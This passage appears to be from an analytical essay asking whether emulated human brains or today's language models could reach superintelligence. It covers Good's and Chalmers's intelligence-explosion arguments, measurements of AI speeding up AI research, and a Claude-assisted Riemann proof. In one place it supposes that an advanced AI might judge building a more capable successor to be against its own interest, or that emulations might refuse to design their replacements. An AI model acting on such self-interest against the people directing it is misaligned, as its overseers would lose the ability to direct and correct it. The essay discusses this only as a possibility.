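An emulation avoids these constraints almost entirely, since it isn't born and runs on electricity. In a larger biological brain, signals also have further to travel and arrive later, which modern medicine can't fix, but engineers can set the delays in a simulated brain to whatever they like. A larger emulation would need more computing power, but its owner could decide whether the extra ability was worth the expense.

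The second answer is that evolution couldn't make the change. Bostrom and colleagues divide such cases into three kinds in their 2021 chapter. Some improvements are beyond evolution altogether, such as growing silicon chips to assist neurons. Others would require several changes at once, each harmful without the rest. Their example is the appendix. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so evolution can't remove it gradually. The third kind is possible but slow. They calculate that a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, so useful mutations could easily have appeared and not yet spread.

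A direct link between a brain and a database is an example of the first kind and needs no further justification. The second kind requires Chalmers's hill-leaping, and engineers would have to know which changes to combine. Trying small edits one at a time gets stuck where evolution does, because it also rejects any step that is harmful by itself.

The third answer is that evolution selects for something other than what people want. Formal mathematics and reading are so recent that there has been little selection for either. Bostrom and colleagues would not be surprised if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved both, perhaps by giving up some of the cortex that now handles smell or navigation. An emulated mathematician would have little need for a sense of smell, or for constant alertness to possible predators, which makes it harder to concentrate on reading.

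The challenge is strongest against changes to the brain's overall settings. If a slightly higher firing threshold or a faster rate of learning made people better at everything, evolution could have produced it with a small genetic change and little extra energy, so these settings are probably already close to a good compromise. For example, learning faster might make the brain forget sooner, and a simulated brain would have the same trade-off. Bostrom and colleagues urge similar caution about drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions. An emulation that ran without sleep to save time might lose the benefits of those functions.

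### Edits that damage a mind

The writer in the online discussion points out that a small stroke usually does not destroy a person's mind, and infers that engineers could remove or replace parts of an emulation without breaking it. This is reasonable, but a brain that tolerates damage is not necessarily easy to improve. If it has spare capacity or other parts that can compensate, it may respond as weakly to a helpful edit as to a harmful one.

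Small harms can also add up. If each edit had a 95% chance of doing no lasting harm, a copy with 50 edits would have only about an 8% chance of escaping harm. Engineers could go back to a saved copy, but only if they noticed the problem. They would easily notice if a copy could no longer speak, but one that had become slightly overconfident, or had lost interest in checking its own work, might do well on tests for a long time and then waste years on a bad idea. Many failed variants might also be conscious people who were confused or in pain, which is a serious moral objection to the method.

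The writer in the discussion still expects altered versions to replace the first emulations almost immediately. He calls these versions "neuromorphic", meaning inspired by the brain but not faithful to it. Employers would prefer workers who concentrated better and had faster links to other software, and an emulation that controlled its own design might choose to improve itself. These are good reasons to think people would try. The claim that they would succeed quickly depends on his forecast that cheap experiments would soon reveal how the brain's structure produces its abilities. He holds that forecast with "considerable but not complete certainty".

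Nobody has emulated a mammal yet, so no experiment on one has tested that forecast. The evidence from people and apes makes it plausible that some change to a copied human brain would make it more able than its original, especially a change such as adding neurons, whose main drawbacks an emulation would avoid. The evidence does not show whether the best available changes would produce a slightly better physicist or something as far beyond her as she is beyond a chimpanzee. Researchers with an emulated mouse could begin to find out by enlarging the mouse's cortex and measuring how much faster it learned a maze.

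## Whether later generations would cross the threshold

If an altered copy was only slightly more able than its original but was better at designing machines, it might design something more able than itself, which might then do the same. In that case the first functional copy of a brain could fall well short of superintelligence and still lead to a machine that reached it.

Engineers could produce a new generation by moving the same copy to newer hardware, which would make it faster or cheaper to run, or by altering the copy, with the uncertain results just described. The copies could also design an entirely new system, which would then design its own successor. Arguments for runaway machine intelligence mostly concern new designs, because a series of them could exceed the human brain's limits.

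### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic argument is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which imagines a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. In the passage Chalmers quotes, Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

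Good's argument begins with a machine that is already far better than any person at everything, including design. A faithful copy of an engineer could design nothing that the original engineer couldn't, given the same time and tools. Good did not expect a copy to come first, since he thought people would need to understand more about the brain, human thought or both before they could build his machine. Applying his argument to a copied brain therefore requires an added first step, from a machine that equals people to one that exceeds them.

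### Chalmers's chain of designers

Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into the third step of his own argument, which says that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He numbers the machines. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, whether human or artificial, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. After that, AIₙ₊₁ is any system that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The argument runs:

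1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above zero, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.
4. So, if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

The first premise is true by definition. The third could fail if no number of increases of size δ added up to the gap between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers rules this out by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

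The second premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design something at least 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could produce.

His formal version makes the starting point clearer. Let *G*(*x*) be the intelligence of a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the intelligence of the best system that *x* can create. Two conditions have to hold:

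- People can create something more intelligent than themselves, so *G*′(people) > *G*(people).
- If one system in the chain is more intelligent than another, its advantage as a designer is at least as large, so *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

If people then create a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, that system can create one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and so on. A faithful copy has the same *G* as the original and therefore the same *G*′. If people could copy themselves but not create anything more intelligent, the first condition would fail and the sequence would never begin, even if the second condition held.

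Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, over perhaps a hundred generations. He adds that the chain could in principle start below human level, and mentions Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", a theoretical design for programs that improve themselves. A chain that started there wouldn't require anyone to copy a brain, but in 2012 Chalmers remarked that attempts to build Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory.

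A weakness of the thesis is that nobody has a scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning. A series of machines that rises from 100 to 10,000 on one scale rises only from 2 to 4 on a scale that uses the base-10 logarithm of the same scores. Chalmers acknowledges that an argument of this kind can work on one scale and fail on another, but answers that the scale must fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough. That is reasonable, but people have no ordinary judgements about minds far beyond their own. The thesis is easier to test for a particular ability such as programming, where people can at least compare how long two systems take to write the same program.

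Chalmers suspects that the success of his whole argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in the 2012 symposium focused on it.

### Getting the first improvement

A builder with a human-level copy could try to take the missing first step by altering the copy, speeding it up or running many copies. A successful alteration would itself be that step. Speed and numbers would allow far more design work, but each designer would still be at human level, and it isn't obvious that this would be enough. Chalmers uses "failure of takeoff" for the pessimistic possibility that more intelligent systems could exist but human intelligence isn't enough to create them.

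There are good reasons to doubt that human-level designers would be stuck at human level. They can divide a design between them, test the parts and keep what works, as the engineers who build airliners already do, so no one has to understand the whole design at once. Evolution also produced human intelligence without being intelligent, though it took an enormous amount of time, and human-level designers might need a long time too.

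Suppose that designing the first AI+ would take 10 million person-years of research. A field of 10,000 people would need a thousand years. A thousand emulated researchers running a thousand times faster than people would need ten years, if their experiments didn't slow them down. If the design is beyond human ability, neither group would ever finish. Speed and numbers therefore mainly affect when the first AI+ arrives, though a difference of almost a thousand years could easily determine whether anyone is still alive when it does.

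### Steady, growing and shrinking gains

Whether the chain reaches superintelligence depends on how each generation's gain compares with the previous generation's. Chalmers uses 10% gains as an example, and the target in the table is his multiple of 100.

| Gain at each generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 10%, then 11%, then 12.1%, each gain a tenth larger than the last | Passes 100 times the starting level after 20 generations |
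| A steady 10% | Passes 100 times after 49 generations |
| A steady 1% | Passes 100 times after 463 generations |
| 10%, then 9%, then 8.1%, each gain a tenth smaller than the last | Never passes about 2.65 times |
| 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, each gain half the last | Never passes about 1.21 times |

Even a slight shrinkage in the gains makes a large difference. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the series never triples the starting level, although its first few generations would look much like those of the series that grows without limit. After three generations of machines, an observer might not be able to tell which series they were in.

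McDermott objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each increase to be at least δ, so McDermott was describing a different series. This reply is logically correct, but Chalmers grants that a critic can still question whether each machine will manage an increase that large.

He argues that later generations would cross the threshold because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of importance. On this view, a 10% gain in ability might lead to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. But Turing was also a trained mathematician, working when others were pursuing similar ideas. The comparison shows that a small advantage can decide who makes a discovery first.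 It is weak evidence that each discovery makes the next one easier, and in many fields the easy discoveries come first.

### A speed explosion

A related argument doesn't require any machine to become more intelligent. Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, wrote in 1996. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of work by human-level designers, and the designers run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on. The time that has passed after *n* doublings is

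2 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years,

which never reaches four. In theory, speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

This argument suits a faithful emulation better than Good's does, because it starts from designers who are no more capable than people. The intelligence explosion and the speed explosion are logically independent, but Chalmers notes that they would work well together. If each new machine were 10% more intelligent as well as faster, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

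Chalmers says that relativity and quantum mechanics both prevent speed from rising indefinitely, and that finite energy would do so even without them. The schedule breaks down long before those limits. After ten doublings, the designers think 1,024 times faster than people and have about 34 hours left before the four years are up. After twenty, they have two minutes left and must design, manufacture and install the next chip within one minute. The designers would experience that minute as two years, but the factory would not run any faster.

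A more realistic schedule adds a fixed delay to every generation. If manufacturing always takes three months, the ten doublings take about six and a half years instead of four. After that, the designers' thinking time hardly matters, and speed doubles every three months, or sixteenfold each year, for as long as the physical limits allow. On the same schedule, 49 generations with steady 10% gains in intelligence would take a little over 16 years. The delay rules out infinite speed but is consistent with Chalmers's conclusion, which is only that AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.

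But the argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. Yudkowsky later marked his article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

### Skill, experiments and motives

The chain could also stop if a machine did better on every test of intelligence but was no better at designing machines. Chalmers can avoid this by applying his argument to design ability instead of intelligence, but then programming, for example, might improve without much else improving. He replies that a good enough designer could deliberately build systems with other abilities. He also expects enough abilities to rise together to make the result interesting, though he regards this as an open question.

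This is especially a problem for machines that are unlike people. An emulated engineer has the usual human mix of skills, and her first successor might too, but later designs could keep improving at a narrow kind of engineering.

The time experiments take is a more practical obstacle. If designers had to train and observe each new mind for five years, 49 generations would take 245 years, and faster thinking would not help much. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this by separating three quantities: how strongly an improvement in AI feeds back into research, how long that takes, and how much harder further improvements become. Strong feedback can still be slow if the delay is long. Chalmers's replies about scarce resources concern energy and money more than waiting. He thinks that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations and that AI+ systems would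 find new ones.

He expects motives to be the most likely obstacle. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might see that creating a more intelligent successor was not in its interest. If the first AI+ wanted to create greater ones, that alone might be enough for the process to continue. If an AI+ with that aim came later, other systems might stop it. Emulations would probably share the basic values of the people they were copied from, so some would refuse to design their replacements. But thousands of people already work on machines that may replace them, and an owner who wanted willing emulations could scan some of those people.

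### AI that speeds up AI research

No human brain has been emulated, so nobody can observe emulations designing their successors. The nearest evidence comes from companies whose AI models, which are not copies of brains, now help build the next models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" in *When AI builds itself* to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

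In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work with no human involved. At AL4, the model "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where the model does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher. None of the areas the company measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic describes the index as a prototype.

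A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but the percentage doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times faster. The gain could be higher, because the model also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervision takes time. Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster with AI's help, but it did not yet believe that the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

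METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, then made its own estimate from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports the main result, published in November. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the company's own benchmark index. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about this share. It did not think growth in computing power explained the change.

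The same article gives reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the acceleration, which accounts for more of the uncertainty, was 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report. In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. He also reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

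In informal polls on Slack, some employees thought that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but progress was only about twice as fast. Some were probably overestimating, and some may really have written code 12 times faster and then waited for experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how far real research has been automated. It proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital.

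### How strong the feedback is

Doubling the speed of research would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the resulting models sped up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this requirement into a condition that researchers can try to measure.

They use elasticities. The elasticity ε of one quantity to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1%. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Let *Ȧ* be the rate at which researchers improve it, and *C* the capabilities of the resulting models. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

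ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term covers how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it has been well below 1, so researchers have needed ever more effort to keep growth steady. The second term is the new feedback, in which better algorithms produce better models, which help find better algorithms.

A total of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, which corresponds to Chalmers's proportionate gains if every generation takes equally long. Below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but efficiency doesn't necessarily hit a ceiling. If the total were a constant 0.5, efficiency would grow roughly as the square of time, so a field that had been going for ten years would reach about 100 times its present efficiency after another ninety. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, but a total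 below 1 doesn't show that later machines would stay near human level.

To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which puts the return to research at about 1. They put ε(*C*, *A*) at about 6.5. For the feedback to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index then has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents.

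On these numbers, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. If something outside the loop raised research effort by 1%, the resulting models would add about 0.6%, the models after those about 0.36%, and so on. Each addition would be smaller than the last, but the total increase would still be substantial, at about 2.5% including the original 1%.

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. One estimate listed in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, the required return would drop to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would already be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would push the requirement back up. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.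 In a note for METR (2026), two of them list several bottlenecks that could keep an acceleration from lasting, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

One such bottleneck is a part of the work that AI can't improve. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI helps to reduce the computing needed for only one of them. Even if that process comes to need a thousandth as much, overall efficiency does not quite double. The result would be a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more broadly that adding more agents and computing to a problem brings more repetition and waste, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

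### What would be different for emulations

Current models have apparently sped up the design of their successors before they could do a whole research project alone, which suggests that machines, including copied brains, do not have to exceed people to speed up this work. Emulated researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. A thousand emulations would compete for those chips, and would also need many chips to run on.

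On the other hand, emulations would avoid one of the main bottlenecks, which is that today's models are uneven and people still make many of the decisions about what to try. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. An accurate emulation of a good researcher would have her judgement from the start, so a company with enough emulations could hand over the whole job to them at once, without waiting for AL4 to become AL5.

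Their disadvantage is that more efficient software would let the company run more copies of the same person, or run them faster, but would not make each copy more able. For individual ability, ε(*C*, *A*) is therefore zero.

Efficiency could still feed back into research by increasing the number of researchers, but this feedback may be weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share also measures how much progress depends on researchers, 1% more of them would raise research effort by only about a third of 1%. With a return to research of 1, the feedback would be about a third of what is needed to cross the threshold. It would be stronger if the experiments also consisted of running emulations, because efficiency gains would then reduce the computing that experiments need too. In either case, the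 feedback would end once engineers had removed all the computing that the brain's work does not require.

To increase ability as well as numbers, emulated researchers would have to alter themselves successfully or work on a system that better algorithms would improve. That system could be a machine that reproduces the brain's learning method or a descendant of today's language models.

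## What AI built without copying a brain shows

Today's language models are also evidence on whether copying a brain is necessary for superhuman intelligence, which is a separate question from whether it would be enough. If machines can exceed people without reproducing a brain, then copying one is unnecessary. A very fast emulation might still be superintelligent, and so might a machine that has nothing in common with a brain.

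One machine built without copying a brain would be enough to show that copying is unnecessary, if it beat the best people in practically every field, as Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires. No such machine exists. But some machines now beat nearly everybody at particular tasks, and their builders did not scan or simulate any brains.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, and it passed within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities'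 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs accepted every step.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the two divided the work. Alpöge, the mathematician, started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had supplied.

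Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months. Some evidence supports this: in August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to resolve the hypothesis and failed, though it produced a related new result. But Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, which may have been stronger, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to him.

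Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably their hardest mental activity. That goes a little too far, since a person and an AI produced the proof together. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has also drafted a different, 940-page proof without AI, though by his own account it is far from ready (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Still, people had sought a proof for 167 years, and Claude supplied steps in it that one of the ablest mathematicians alive could not yet fully explain.

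Commenters objected to Deutsch that someone can check an argument without understanding it, and the proof is also a real example of this. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields Medalist James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. Deutsch would expect people to understand it eventually. By the end of November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published an explanation of the central steps.

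### Two out of sixty-eight

To find out how often the methods behind a famous success fail, someone has to choose the problems in advance and count every attempt.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model of that name in September 2026, reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems whose answers mathematicians already know. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a harder test of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose only conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with 72 hours of working time, $300 to spend and no internet connection, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

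The fall from 98% to 3% does not show that the model is worse than people at open problems, because nobody had solved any of the 68. A mathematician with $300 and three days for each would almost certainly have scored zero. The format may also understate what the model can do. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind both tests, points out that writing a new result in Lean takes extra work beyond finding it.

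Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the results, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs OpenAI published that month. AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results, so outsiders don't know how many attempts failed or what each success cost.

### Tasks that people can already do

Tests on ordinary professional work compare AI with humans more directly. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of complex published cases in a simulation where it could question the patient and order tests, while general practitioners and internists diagnosed 36%. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that the doctors worked alone, with reference materials, and that the study did not include the specialists or medical teams who usually handle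 such cases. The system did far better than typical doctors on these cases, but the study doesn't show that it outperforms the best doctors.

Machines do less well on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real jobs that clients had given to freelancers. A machine receives the client's request and files, and evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the work the client accepted. In November 2026, according to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99 jobs (41.25%) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 51 jobs.

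Freelancers effectively score 100% on these jobs because researchers kept only work that a client had accepted, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the machine. It is also unfair because a different freelancer could do each job, and a good programmer might fail at most of the design work. Completing 99 jobs might be an excellent score compared with any one person's, but it is poor compared with the best person for each job, which is the comparison Bostrom's definition requires.

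AI agents show a similar gap when they do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

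Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may judge an approach harshly if it differs from their own. The test also dates from July, and AI has improved quickly since. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters until recently expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. But the experiment's great advantage is that the papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers.

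Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, observes that superhuman research has arrived before AI that can act on its own across the real world. He calls this order a lucky coincidence, since AI companies are training their models for both, but differences in how easily work can be tested probably explain it better. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A computer can mark a million attempted proofs overnight, and a developer can train a model on the marks, but nobody can mark that many attempts to choose a worthwhile research question. If this is right, testability explains both the failure in Kirgis's experiment and the success with the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge's problem came with an exact statement and a reliable way to recognise a solution.

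### Why "superhuman" fits these systems badly

Under that definition, an excellent result in one field can't make up for a poor one in another. Practical work is often limited by its weakest part in the same way. Suppose a research project has five stages, and a machine does four of them better than anyone but gets the fifth right only 40% of the time. Working alone, it will complete at most 40% of its projects, and getting better at the other four stages won't raise that limit. A human partner who is good at the fifth stage would remove the problem, which may be roughly what Alpöge did for Claude.

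Because people's abilities tend to go together, we can safely assume that someone who has proved a great theorem can also follow a recipe and notice when a friend is upset. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. With current systems, each ability needs its own test, because success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

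An emulation would not pose this difficulty, because it would have the same profile of abilities as the person it copied, including ordinary ones that nobody thinks to test, such as planning a wedding. We would already know what that person could do, so to decide whether a fast emulation was superhuman, we would only have to ask how much speed adds in each field.

Chalmers's levels also fit awkwardly with a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis but fails most freelance jobs, since it may be near AI+ in one respect and below AI in another. His own suggestion of comparing particular capacities works better here, but it means that machines become superhuman gradually, in one field after another, rather than at a single moment.

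Averaging scores across fields would not solve this, because the average depends on which tests researchers include. General wisdom is hard to mark at all, and researchers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, which machines seem to learn best.

### Whether language models copy the brain in part

Somebody might object that these systems are partial copies of the brain. They learn from text that people wrote, and their internal patterns resemble patterns in the brain.

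The models depend on human text, but learning from it does not copy the brain's computation, because a different computation could produce the same text. The models can also do more than repeat what they have read. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions to Bloom's conjectures had to be new, because nobody had proved or disproved any of the conjectures when he selected them, and the models that Epoch AI tested had finished learning from text before any solution appeared.

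It still could not have interpreted the conjectures without human mathematics to learn from. So these systems show that builders don't need to copy a brain, though they may still need what people have written. That need hardly matters in practice, because the writing already exists.

The resemblance to brain activity takes more explaining. In a typical study, *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), seven people listened to autobiographical stories while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains, which rises where neurons are active. The researchers ran the same words through language models and recorded the models' internal states. They then predicted the activity of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, with an equation of this form:

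*ŷ*(*t*) = *w*₁·*m*(*t*−1) + *w*₂·*m*(*t*−2) + *w*₃·*m*(*t*−3) + *w*₄·*m*(*t*−4)

Here *m*(*t*) is the model's state at scan *t*, and each *w* is a list of weights. The equation uses four earlier scans because blood flow lags behind the words by about two to eight seconds. The researchers chose the weights using nine stories and tested the predictions on another, scoring each voxel by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They considered only voxels with a "noise ceiling" above 0.4, where the recordings were clean enough for a good model to score reasonably well.

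Correlations in such studies are easy to overinterpret. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the prediction explains, so a voxel with a correlation of 0.4 would have 84% of its variation unexplained, though some of that is noise.

The match does seem to reflect something about content. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compared six models, each specialised in a different cognitive domain. For each domain, it identified the relevant brain regions from earlier scanning studies and ranked the models by how much better they predicted activity inside those regions than outside. Specialised models matched their corresponding regions better.

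Larger models also tend to match the brain better, but with diminishing returns. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a study in which the quality of the predictions rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added the same amount. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites another in which the match stopped improving once models reached around human-level competence in language. If that holds generally, models have kept improving at mathematics without becoming more like brains by this measure. If their progress came from copying the brain more closely, we would expect the match to have kept improving too.

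A good match between a model and the brain can also arise without copying. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes one view, that brains and models form similar general representations because they learn from similar material. Two students' notes on the same lecture would predict each other quite well even if one student understood the argument and the other memorised it. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) adds that successfully predicting neural activity from a model's state does not show which parts of that state carry the useful information.

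A good match also doesn't make a model an emulation. These experiments test only whether a model's state contains information about the brain's state at about the same time. A model could pass even if it moves from one state to the next by a completely different rule than the brain does. And the volunteers were listening to stories, so the experiments didn't test whether a model does mathematics the way a mathematician does.

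### What follows for the competing views

An AI system that was not copied from a brain helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is evidence against the view that only a copied brain could surpass people. Those who hold that view could reply that mathematics is special, and that wisdom, social skill and the choice of good questions need a brain's design. The freelance jobs and the two unpublished papers are consistent with that reply, but also with the simpler explanation that developers have not yet found good ways to train machines on such work.

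The proof also makes it harder to believe that human intelligence is near a peak, at least in mathematics. Chollet could answer that Claude is a new part of the mathematician's environment, and that his view predicts large gains from a better environment. That is fair, but when Claude supplies steps the mathematician cannot yet explain, it is doing much of the thinking that Chollet attributes to the brain.

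None of this shows whether a copy would be enough. Claude's success in mathematics comes from a different design and different training, so it is not evidence about what a faster or altered human brain could do. An emulation of Alpöge running a thousand times faster might have found the proof alone in a few months, or it might have spent centuries of its own time on approaches that didn't work.

The results bear more directly on Byrnes's claim that language models will not reach superintelligence. His argument that imitation levels off around what people already know looks weaker now that models have contributed new proofs. It also applies less to current models, because developers no longer rely on imitation alone. OpenAI lists reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, among the methods behind GPT-6 Astra. If rewards for checkable answers produced the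 new mathematics, Byrnes may have been right that imitation levels off but wrong about how language models would develop.

Byrnes's more recent doubt, that models could build up new knowledge for years without people, remains untested. The Erdős attempts lasted three days and the research experiment six, and a mathematician directed the Riemann proof throughout. Kirgis's result favours Byrnes, since the agents failed at the open-ended part of research, which they would have to do themselves without people. Strong evidence against him would be a group of models that, left alone with a large computing budget, chose their own questions and produced a new branch of mathematics that human experts found worth studying.
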